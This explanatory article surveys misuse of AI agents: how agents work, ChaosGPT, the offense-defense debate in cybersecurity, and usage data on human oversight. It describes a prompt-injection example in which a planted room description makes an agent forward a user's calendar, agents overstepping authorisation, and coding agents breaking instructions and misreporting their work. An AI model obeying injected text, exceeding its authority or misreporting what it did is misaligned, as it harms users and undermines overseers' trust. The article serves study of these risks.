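# Misuse of AI agents that act on the internet and in software: evidence and safeguards

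## What a language-model agent is and what counts as misusing one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering. The model is the same kind of program used in chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Ordinary software makes the model an agent by treating some of its text as commands, carrying them out in a browser, mailbox or command line, and feeding the results back to the model. People use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and shop. The same abilities are useful for fraud and for breaking into computers, so the misuse of agents now has its own tests, case reports and safeguards.

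Definitions of an agent differ in emphasis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses autonomy: an agent uses tools and pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent by its parts, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the code that gives the model tools and lets it choose among actions. The shortest definition is "models using tools in a loop", which the programmer Willison (2025) heard Hannah Moran of the AI developer Anthropic give at a conference.

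Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for programmers, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model itself chooses the next step. It calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the steps in advance and the model only fills them in. Some of Anthropic's customers call both "agents", so a company that reports using agents may mean software in which the model decides very little.

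### The loop, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find a meeting room for six people on Thursday afternoon, book it and tell the others.

1. **Goal.** The scaffolding passes the request to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools: here a calendar, the room-booking page and email.
2. **Plan.** The model writes out a rough order of work. It will look for an hour when all six are free, then for a room, then book, then write to the group.
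3. **Tool call.** The model produces a line of text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a calendar search for six names on Thursday. The scaffolding recognises the line and runs the search.
4. **Result.** The scaffolding adds the outcome to the text that the model works from: everyone is free from two until four.
5. **Next step.** The model takes in the whole record so far and chooses again. This time it calls the booking page, which shows one room large enough, free from three.

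Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the agent has booked the room and sent the message, or until it asks the worker a question. Programmers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic calls the results in step 4 "ground truth" because they let the agent base its plan on what has actually happened. Some errors can still go unnoticed. If the model gets the date wrong in its first search, every later step uses the wrong date, and the guide warns of such compounding errors.

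How far an agent can reach depends on its tools. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, read screenshots, moved a cursor and typed as a person would, so it could use websites whose owners had done nothing to support it. Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a successor, listed a browser, a command line with limited network access and connections to outside services such as Google Drive.

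The scaffolding also handles memory. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffolding sends it the record each time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so for longer tasks the agent saves notes or files and reads them again later.

Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. OpenAI sorted Operator's possible actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them, according to its *Operator System Card* (2025). Operator was to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email, and to refuse stock trades. On email sites, it paused whenever the user stopped watching. The owner of the room-booking agent might let it read calendars freely but require it to show them each message before sending it.

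A chatbot usually answers one prompt and waits for the next, and a person reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. With an agent, that person may see only the final result. NIST distinguishes agents by their ability to make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". This distinction is useful for understanding misuse because a chatbot can draft a fraudulent email, while an agent with a mailbox can also send it and handle the replies. A model's training to refuse harmful requests also does not carry over reliably when the model is used as an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with such requests than the same model in a chatbot.

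### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

This design reached the general public in the spring of 2023. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed an objective and up to five sub-goals, and the program broke these into smaller tasks, searched the web and saved files. It soon topped the list of trending projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People tried using it to research markets, outline podcasts, write small programs, compare headphones and invent recipes.

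One user gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and called the result ChaosGPT. Futurism described a roughly 25-minute video of the run, in which the agent could browse the internet and read and write files. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, a few Google searches led it to the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear weapon ever tested. Beyond that, it only posted hostile remarks about humankind on Twitter. The run is weak evidence of danger, since none of the agent's tools gave it a way to get from a search result to a weapon. It does show that someone gave the agent a destructive goal within two weeks of AutoGPT's release.

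AutoGPT was not much better at harmless work. It tended to repeat the same sub-task, which developers attributed to its poor record of what it had already done. GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text, which made this worse. AutoGPT also judged its progress by its own output, so mistakes accumulated with nobody there to correct them. Each round required another paid call to GPT-4, which cost at least three cents per thousand tokens (about 750 words) of input and six cents per thousand tokens of output. An agent stuck in a loop therefore spent money without making progress, and Fortune (2023) warned of substantial bills. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, reported that the program kept going until it finished the task or used up the money in the account. The project's documentation cautioned that its "continuous mode" might carry out actions "you would not usually authorize".

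Agents have since become able to complete much longer tasks. The non-profit METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to do it. METR's main measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, which was about four minutes for GPT-4. By November 2026, on a newer set of tasks, the best models could finish work that takes a person about a week, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

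### Who is behind the harm

An agent can do damage because its user wants it to, because an outsider has taken control of it, or because it exceeds its instructions without anyone intending harm. OpenAI used much the same division for Operator, based on whether the user, the website or the model was "misaligned".

Misuse here means a person deliberately directing an agent towards an unlawful or harmful end. One of OpenAI's examples is a request to order a regulated chemical for delivery to a home address, which Operator declined. Failed attempts count, so ChaosGPT is a case of misuse even if it was meant as a joke. Bengio and colleagues define "malicious use" similarly, as using something to cause harm intentionally. Developers' own rules are broader. OpenAI's guidelines for Operator forbid spam, and also forbid misleading other people about how far they are dealing with an agent, which may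 be legal in many places. When a developer reports banning accounts for misuse, it is reporting breaches of its rules, some of which will not be crimes.

In hijacking, also called prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that someone else's agent reads. For example, an attacker might edit a meeting room's description to include an order to forward the reader's calendar to an outside address. An office worker's agent reads the description while looking for a room and forwards the calendar. NIST attributes this weakness to the way current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input for the model, without clearly separating them. The user is the victim, and the attacker may never have opened an account with the agent's developer.

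An agent oversteps if, for example, every room is taken on Thursday and it cancels another team's booking to free one, which the worker never asked it to do. It may carry out each action competently, but the action is outside what it was authorised to do. A slip, by contrast, is a mistake in carrying out the task, though neither failure requires anyone to intend harm. Slips were common enough in early products. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, it counted 13 errors, five of them hard to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. Developers now test directly for overstepping, and the results differ widely between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra in none.

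The division matters because a safeguard that works in one case can be useless in another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against hijacking, where the user's request was innocent. A confirmation prompt can stop a hijacked or overstepping agent if an honest user reads it and refuses, but it won't stop a fraudster, who will approve the action. Researchers also study these cases separately. NIST asked for evidence on hijacking, on tampered models and on untampered models that pursue the wrong objective, and expressly excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. A figure for how "secure" an agent is may therefore be unrelated to how easily a criminal could use it.

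Telling the cases apart afterwards is harder. When an agent enters a company's server, the company sees much the same traffic whether a criminal sent the agent, a hijacker diverted it, or it entered without anyone directing it to. The instructions that would show which of these happened are in the user's or the developer's records.

### Dual-use tasks and authorisation

Even when the instructions are known, it can be unclear whether a task is misuse. Some tasks are dual-use, meaning they can serve lawful or harmful ends, and computer security is the standard example. Bengio and colleagues define penetration testing as authorised experts or AI systems simulating attacks to find and fix weaknesses, and hacking as exploiting such weaknesses to gain unauthorised access, disrupt operations or extract information. A security firm's agent testing a shop's website could make the same tool calls in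 the same order as a thief's agent looking for customers' card numbers, but the firm's work is lawful because the shop hired the firm and consented to the test.

An agent normally has only the user's word that a website's owner has consented to what the user is asking for. If a developer trains its model to refuse all such requests, people who repair websites can't use it, but a model that accepts every claim of permission will help thieves who lie.

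Consent also has limits. A shop that agrees to a test of its website has not agreed to a test of its payment provider, so a lawful job can become unlawful if the agent follows a link from one to the other. This is one reason overstepping belongs in a discussion of misuse. Authorisation also differs from technical access. An agent may hold a password that opens the payroll files because an administrator was careless, but that does not give the worker who runs the agent the right to read them.

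However, authorisation does not always determine whether a dual-use task is misuse. Collecting ten years of a named person's public posts may be research for a journalist or preparation for blackmail, and often there is no owner whose consent would decide the matter. The difference then depends on what the user intends to do with the posts, which is harder to check than a signed contract.

### Uplift

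Whether misuse of agents is a serious problem depends both on whether an agent can do the harmful thing and on uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with AI than without it. Bengio and colleagues describe an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform on a task with an AI system and with some baseline, such as internet access alone. They use "marginal risk" to mean how much a new model adds to the risk from models and other technologies that already exist. ChaosGPT provided almost no uplift and added almost no marginal risk, since anyone with a search engine could have found the same pages.

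A study of a harmless task shows how researchers measure the help a model gives people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That number depends on the baseline. METR compared a newer model with an older one, so it measured the gain from upgrading rather than the gain over working unaided.

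An agent can give criminals two kinds of uplift, which call for different evidence. It may let a beginner do something he could not do before, which a test can detect by giving beginners the task with and without the agent. It may also let a practised fraudster defraud far more people in a day without giving him any new ability. A pass-or-fail test would miss this second kind of uplift because the fraudster passes with or without the agent.

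## Arguments that agents will widen misuse, and arguments that they will not

The case that agents will widen misuse is mostly economic. Fraud and computer intrusion take hours of work, some of it skilled, and the effort deters many people. If an agent does part of the work, crime takes less labour and skill, and one person can run many attempts at once. An agent's mistakes also matter less to a criminal than to an honest business. Critics answer that a lack of labour was often not what limited crime, and that defenders have agents too.

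Writers made most of this case in 2023, when agents could do very little. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued that whoever deploys a more agentic system than a competitor will probably make more money, because a system that needs less human intervention can do a task more cheaply. They considered a system more agentic the less detail it needs about how to reach a goal, the more directly it acts on the world without a person in between, the more it behaves as if built to pursue a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. They had companies and armies in mind, and they expected mainly gradual harms, such as a few firms gaining too much power. However, the cost argument applies equally to a dishonest user.

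OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) argued that people can monitor networks and respond to intrusions only because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. If agents made attacks cheap while monitoring stayed expensive, systems would become less secure. If the cost of monitoring fell faster than the cost of attacks, they would become safer. OpenAI did not predict which would happen. Schneier and Raghavan's *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* had made a similar argument about fraud that April. The same month, *On AutoGPT*, by the blogger thezvi, took ChaosGPT as a sign that somebody will try even the most destructive instruction almost at once.

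### Cheap labour, and the work that stays expensive

According to Schneier and Raghavan, email fraudsters always had enough replies but too little time for the weeks of conversation it takes to win a victim's trust. Cormac Herley suggested in 2012 that scammers wrote implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most credulous people would answer. If a language model holds the conversations, the scammer no longer has to limit their number. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from a US think tank, applies the same idea to states. A sophisticated cyberattack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which makes it hard to coordinate with an invasion.

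A lawful business shows the arithmetic. A customer owes a firm $500 and has stopped answering. Chasing the invoice pays if

chance of success × $500 > cost of trying.

To come out ahead, a firm trying to collect a $500 invoice needs a better than 10% chance of success if each attempt costs $50 in a clerk's time. If an agent can make the attempt for $0.50, any chance above 0.1% is enough, so the firm can pursue invoices it used to write off. The same reasoning applies to fraud.

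Now suppose that staff must check the account, agree a payment date and record the money for every recovery, and can process only 20 a week. The firm used to chase the 100 customers most likely to pay each week, and a fifth of them paid. That brought in $10,000 and cost $5,000. If an agent chases them equally well, the same 100 attempts cost $50, and the firm's weekly gain rises from $5,000 to $9,950. But the firm still recovers only 20 invoices a week, so chasing another thousand customers would lengthen the queue without bringing in more money.

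Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* applies this objection to cyberattacks. When AI speeds up one step of an attack, the slowest remaining step still limits how fast the attack can proceed. Some of the slow steps, such as laundering the money or hiring skilled people, happen outside the computer. Other steps were already cheap, so automating them changes little. One member of the institute's expert panel said that state hackers generally have the technical means for an operation and lack only the intelligence they need.

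One reply is that bottlenecks can be eased. The firm could spend some of its extra $4,950 on another clerk. Golden Gate Institute itself expects a large effect once AI can handle all the slow steps in a chain, and CNAS thinks future systems could carry out entire cyberattacks without humans. CNAS also qualifies the premise that attempts get cheap, noting that the most capable models need a lot of computation to run.

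An agent may also be worse at the job than the person it replaces. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. Their evidence, which included a randomised experiment, showed that AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Handing borrowers over to human callers after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. Using an agent first may therefore make a later attempt by a person less likely to succeed.

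Comparing attempted thefts with completed ones would show whether the bottlenecks still limit the crime. If fraudulent messages increase tenfold but victims' losses barely rise, something other than the labour of writing to people is the limit. If losses rise proportionally, the bottleneck argument is wrong, at least for that kind of fraud.

### How much skill still matters

According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI reduces the steps and time needed to find a flaw, exploit it and deceive people, so a sophisticated operation takes less money and expertise.

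Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, agrees that AI makes attackers more efficient, able to do more with less. He doubts that it makes them more effective, meaning better at getting in, producing the result they want and staying unnoticed. He thinks language models are bad at the deception attackers rely on and good at the detection defenders rely on. In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws, after submitting nearly 1,000 of them. A security researcher who looked through its profile found many of them fairly basic. Maschmeyer interprets the recorded AI-assisted attacks up to early 2026 in much the same way. He argues that automation may even be a net loss for the best hackers, because models invent facts and tend to rely on known tools that defenders can spot.

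Maschmeyer nevertheless expects crime against poorly protected organisations to get "a major boost". His disagreement with the National Academies is therefore mostly about skilled attackers and well-defended targets. He called the models' lack of originality intrinsic, but this became harder to maintain that same month. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing its ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. His view of detection has more support, as UK government testers found that the model struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. A fairer test of the skill premise would give beginners and experts the same well-defended practice network, with and without an agent. If Maschmeyer's theory is right,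 the agent should help the beginners little and might hold the experts back.

If beginners with agents mostly aim known tools at known weaknesses, ordinary security practice should stop most of them. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that several security professionals make a broader form of this argument. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed to limiting agents' permissions, monitoring them and detecting unusual behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, persist or escape law enforcement.

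These professionals were responding to agents that had broken out of their developers' tests, so their advice only partly applies to criminals' agents. A criminal won't limit his own agent's permissions. Monitoring and prompt repairs by the target work no matter who sent the agent, but many targets do neither. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the dual use gap*, asks who "us" is when people say that AI will defend us, given how much of the world depends on small teams and abandoned software. Break-in rates would help show whether known defences work. If the rates stay flat at organisations that keep up basic controls and climb at similar ones that don't, the defences work and the problem is getting people to adopt them.

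### Many attempts at once

A person can keep up only a few conversations at a time. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that a single scammer could now run hundreds or thousands in parallel, in any language, because developers had got compact models to run on laptops. Many attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 1,000 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000).

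In practice, attempts affect one another. If one employee reports a suspicious email, an administrator may be able to block the rest. The most promising targets also run out, and a bigger campaign is more likely to bring prosecution. A Golden Gate Institute panellist described ransomware gangs, which lock up data and demand payment, all exploiting the same new weakness. Within a couple of weeks they had run out of vulnerable organisations, and attacks fell until the next weakness appeared.

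This protection depends on defenders in different organisations warning each other. It also works better against many attacks than against a few well-made ones, so the institute expects AI that improves the quality of attacks to matter more than AI that increases their number. If detection does limit scale, a smaller share of attempts should succeed as their number grows, and the lulls between waves of ransomware should continue. The lulls would end if agents found new weaknesses as fast as defenders fixed the old ones.

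### Who can afford an agent's mistakes

Language models make mistakes, and in lawful work those mistakes usually cost somebody money. Suppose one in every 200 of the firm's reminders goes to a customer who has already paid, and each mistake costs $2,000 in lost business. That adds an average of $10 to the cost of each try, so the firm needs a 2.1% chance of success instead of 0.1%. A sender who doesn't care about wronging strangers still needs only 0.1%.

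Schneier and Raghavan thought that a model's tendency to make things up confidently, a fault in most jobs, would help a scammer. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to network security. An attacker whose attempt fails can adjust it and try again, whereas a defender's false alarm interrupts legitimate work and a single missed attack can let an intruder in. Golden Gate Institute imagines a security provider for Walmart that tests an AI system for ten months with excellent results, then switches it on in November. The system mistakes the surge of shoppers on Cyber Monday for an attack and blocks millions of them.

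The premise that attackers tolerate errors better than lawful users do fits indiscriminate crime better than an attack on one chosen target. A spy agency may have only a short time to act, and a failed operation can expose its sources. A secret software flaw is expensive to find and loses its value once defenders notice someone using it. Criminals also worry about going too far, and one ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Much lawful work also tolerates errors, because a person checks the result before anyone relies on it.

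Comparing how criminals and companies use the same models would help show whether criminals tolerate more error. If criminals leave agents unattended on tasks for which companies still require a person's approval, they do. But capable groups might keep people in charge of the steps most likely to expose them, and then greater tolerance for error would be found mainly among attackers with little to lose.

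### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders and attackers can use most of the same security tools, which doesn't by itself favour either side. The outcome depends on who can act first on a newly found flaw.

Defenders can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when attackers have nothing to attack. They also know their own systems and spend considerably more in total than attackers do. The National Academies say this could give defenders a lasting advantage, with AI continuously checking, repairing and monitoring systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and if they keep up with new discoveries, but it calls this "far from guaranteed".

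The main difficulty for defenders is that after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, and some old machines never get it. In a review of 183 papers and reports, Potter and colleagues found no work on using AI to install repairs. They also suggest that chance may play a part, because models don't search the same way twice and attackers may find flaws that defenders using the same model have missed. CNAS adds that defenders may be unable to afford to use the most capable AI on all their systems, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one part.

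Potter and colleagues also asked AI and security experts who would benefit more, on a scale from 0 (only attackers) through 50 (parity) to 100 (only defenders). The average answer was 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten. About 29% expected defenders to benefit more even within two years. Only 34 people completed the survey, which spread through professional contacts. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points at ten years, so the average near 50 doesn't mean that most expected parity.

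The National Academies have since reached a similar view, that attackers are ahead in the near term and defenders may be ahead later. Maschmeyer thinks defenders already gain more in conflicts between states, though he allows in *AI in Cyber Conflict* (Irregular Warfare Initiative) that attackers have short-term opportunities. Nearly all of this debate is about computer security. There is even less evidence about influence operations and weapons, and *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the overall balance between offense and defense as unclear and often contentious.

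The dispute over computer security depends largely on how soon after a flaw's discovery most machines have the repair, and how soon somebody exploits it. Researchers could measure both intervals. If AI shortens the time to repair more than the time to exploitation, defenders are gaining. Maschmeyer's forecast is conditional on faster repairs. However, the National Academies warn that there are no widely accepted ways to evaluate how well AI performs attack or defence tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents tentative results from one attempt, which applies nine risk models using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts.

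### What restricting agents would cost

Even someone who accepts that agents widen misuse may oppose restricting them, because restrictions also hurt lawful users. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes agents already helping overstretched security teams detect threats and respond faster. Hartman accepts that safeguards reduce capability and speed somewhat, and wants to manage the risk without needlessly giving up the benefits. In 2023, thezvi argued that people were certain to turn models into agents eventually, so it was better to start with weak ones and learn from the failures than to meet highly capable agents all at once.

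Csernatoni and Pawlak describe two restrictions that affected lawful users very differently. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but gave access to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before others had similar tools. In June 2026 it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. A US government directive, in force when Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in July, barred all foreign nationals from two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled both models for every customer, including those using them for defence.

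The National Academies expect limits on access to delay misuse at best, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will spread similar abilities. The value of a restriction, including any in proposed laws, therefore depends on how soon an equally capable model becomes freely available and how many flaws defenders repair before then. If they repair few, the restriction will have only postponed the attacks while denying lawful users access.

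## Usage records: what people use agents for and how closely they supervise them

How much a restriction would burden lawful users depends on what they use agents for, and developers' logs are the most direct evidence of that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to send requests to Claude models. It also drew on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so a Claude model sorted and rated them.

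The API carries traffic from thousands of customers, so the sample covers many kinds of agent. But each request arrives separately, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same job. If a shop's agent looks up an order, drafts an apology and issues a refund, the sample might include only the refund. The rating model would have the instructions and messages that came with that request, but nobody could follow the whole job.

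Anthropic runs the whole Claude Code product, so it can link the requests in a session from the first prompt to the last and count how often the user stepped in. However, people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software work, so findings about it may not apply to agents that buy things or answer customers.

### What people do with agents

Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample. The rest included customer service, sales, finance and online shopping, each with no more than a few per cent. The software share measures how much agents do in that field, but it is a poor guide to how many people use them for it, because jobs that need more calls get more weight. An agent that edits files in 200 calls counts a hundred times as much as one that books a restaurant table in two.

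The mix of uses looks different depending on what is counted. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Software tools made up 67% of the catalogue and 90% of downloads. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) counted whole agents instead. Of 69 agents that organisations had put to use, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some serving more than one field. A bank's agent that makes three calls to check an invoice adds very little to a sample of tool calls, but this survey counts it the same as a programming agent.

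In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied the agent in Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, between July and October 2025. They classified every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 of its users. Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of requests, learning 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests. One example was a request to unsubscribe from every promotional email that arrives more than twice a month.

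The most common single task, at 9% of requests, was help with course exercises. This category doesn't distinguish tutoring from having the agent do a student's graded work. The classification also has no category for fraud or any other harmful purpose. A request to set up fake accounts would have been counted under account management or "other", so the absence of misuse from these results is not evidence that misuse was rare.

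People use coding agents for much besides writing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. In 56% of sessions, the work was writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, which includes installing, configuring and monitoring it, and 14% were for planning changes or working out how an existing system behaves. The remaining 13% produced data analysis or documents. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21% and data analysis and documents roughly doubled to 20%.

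OpenAI's records show a similar spread. According to *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), the company's coding agent, Codex, had more than five million weekly users in June. About a fifth were knowledge workers, who used it mainly for work such as reports and spreadsheets, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of other users.

Agents are also getting more tools that let them act, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rather than only read or analyse data. Stein estimated that these action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, mainly because of tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The estimate is based on downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

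### How many actions look risky

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the ratings by hand, the model was nearly always right when it rated a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates messages handles text written by people who aren't directing it. At least a quarter of the calls therefore showed no sign of anyone in charge, though a customer's staff may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

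Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

The model also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Showing patients' medical records to users who asked for them scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Automatic cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 for risk, less than putting a bug fix on a live website (3.6), which suggests how rough the scores are. Anthropic uses them to compare actions and puts little weight on any single score.

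The riskiest group in Anthropic's list of examples, with an average risk score of 6.0, consisted of tool calls that hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary-looking software features. Anthropic believes that many such calls came from evaluations, in which testers prompt a model to do something harmful to see whether it will, rather than from real crimes by highly autonomous agents. The tool calls look the same in both cases, and Anthropic also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

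Test runs inflate the apparent amount of misuse, but the method's privacy protections also hide some real misuse. Anthropic left out any group with too few calls or too few customers, so a criminal who uses an unusual method from one or two accounts would not appear. Counting deliberate misuse requires investigating particular accounts and can't be done from sampled traffic alone.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic has given some independent researchers access to data on how people use Claude, and one group found that people bring it high-stakes work more often than expected. The company kept the right to review the researchers' findings for errors, private user information, its own confidential information and anything that could help people break its rules. The last check is reasonable, but it affects research into misuse the most.

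### Approving every step or stepping in

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping.

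Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely have a reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for programming, where people can test the result and undo most mistakes. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from users who never liked the default setting and eventually changed it.

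The interruption rate is weak evidence of vigilance, though. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Much of this is users steering the agent or losing patience. When a user never interrupts, the log is the same whether they watched the whole turn or were away.

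Both rates are averages over everyone at a given level of experience, so they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. The experienced group is also made up of unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

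The timing of interventions matters more for safety than their number. Approvals come before the agent acts, while interruptions come during or after the action. A programmer who notices a bad edit ten minutes later can restore the old file, but a payment or an email to a customer is harder to take back. Stepping in when needed is therefore a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to undo, but a weaker way to supervise work that isn't.

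*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) questions whether people stay able to step in. It argues that agent products give overseers almost none of the means to check the work, and that long use of automation weakens the critical thinking that checking requires. If so, experienced users could be the least able to notice a problem. This is a position paper based on research into automation generally. A more direct test would plant errors in agents' work and compare how many errors users catch when they approve each step with how many they catch when they only monitor.

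*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the companies, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. Far more often, they supervised the agent by letting it finish and then objecting. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected it, rejected the work or reported a failure.

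The two studies disagree about how often the agent stops to ask the user a question. Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found questions in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted the agent. Their volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, and the two teams may have defined a question differently. The disagreement matters because Anthropic presents these pauses as an important form of oversight.

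*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, about a quarter of them from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misreported its own work in 23%, and gone beyond what the programmer asked for in 10%. About 90% of the episodes wasted effort or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. That last figure is shaky because the model that rated severity matched human experts only 64% of the time. The method also misses any problem the programmer never noticed.

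The overall rate of such episodes fell over time, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. False reports are a particular problem for anyone who no longer approves each step and relies on the agent's account of what it did.

### Longer jobs, and several at once

Most users leave the details to the agent. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four prompts. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

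Users who knew their subject delegated more and got better results. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about 12. Novices' sessions succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the method may explain some of the link between them.

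In lawful work, an agent seems to make up for a lack of programming skill better than for a lack of subject knowledge. The same may be true of crime, though we can't tell from these usage records. If so, someone who understands how banks check payments but can't write code would gain more from an agent than someone who can do neither.

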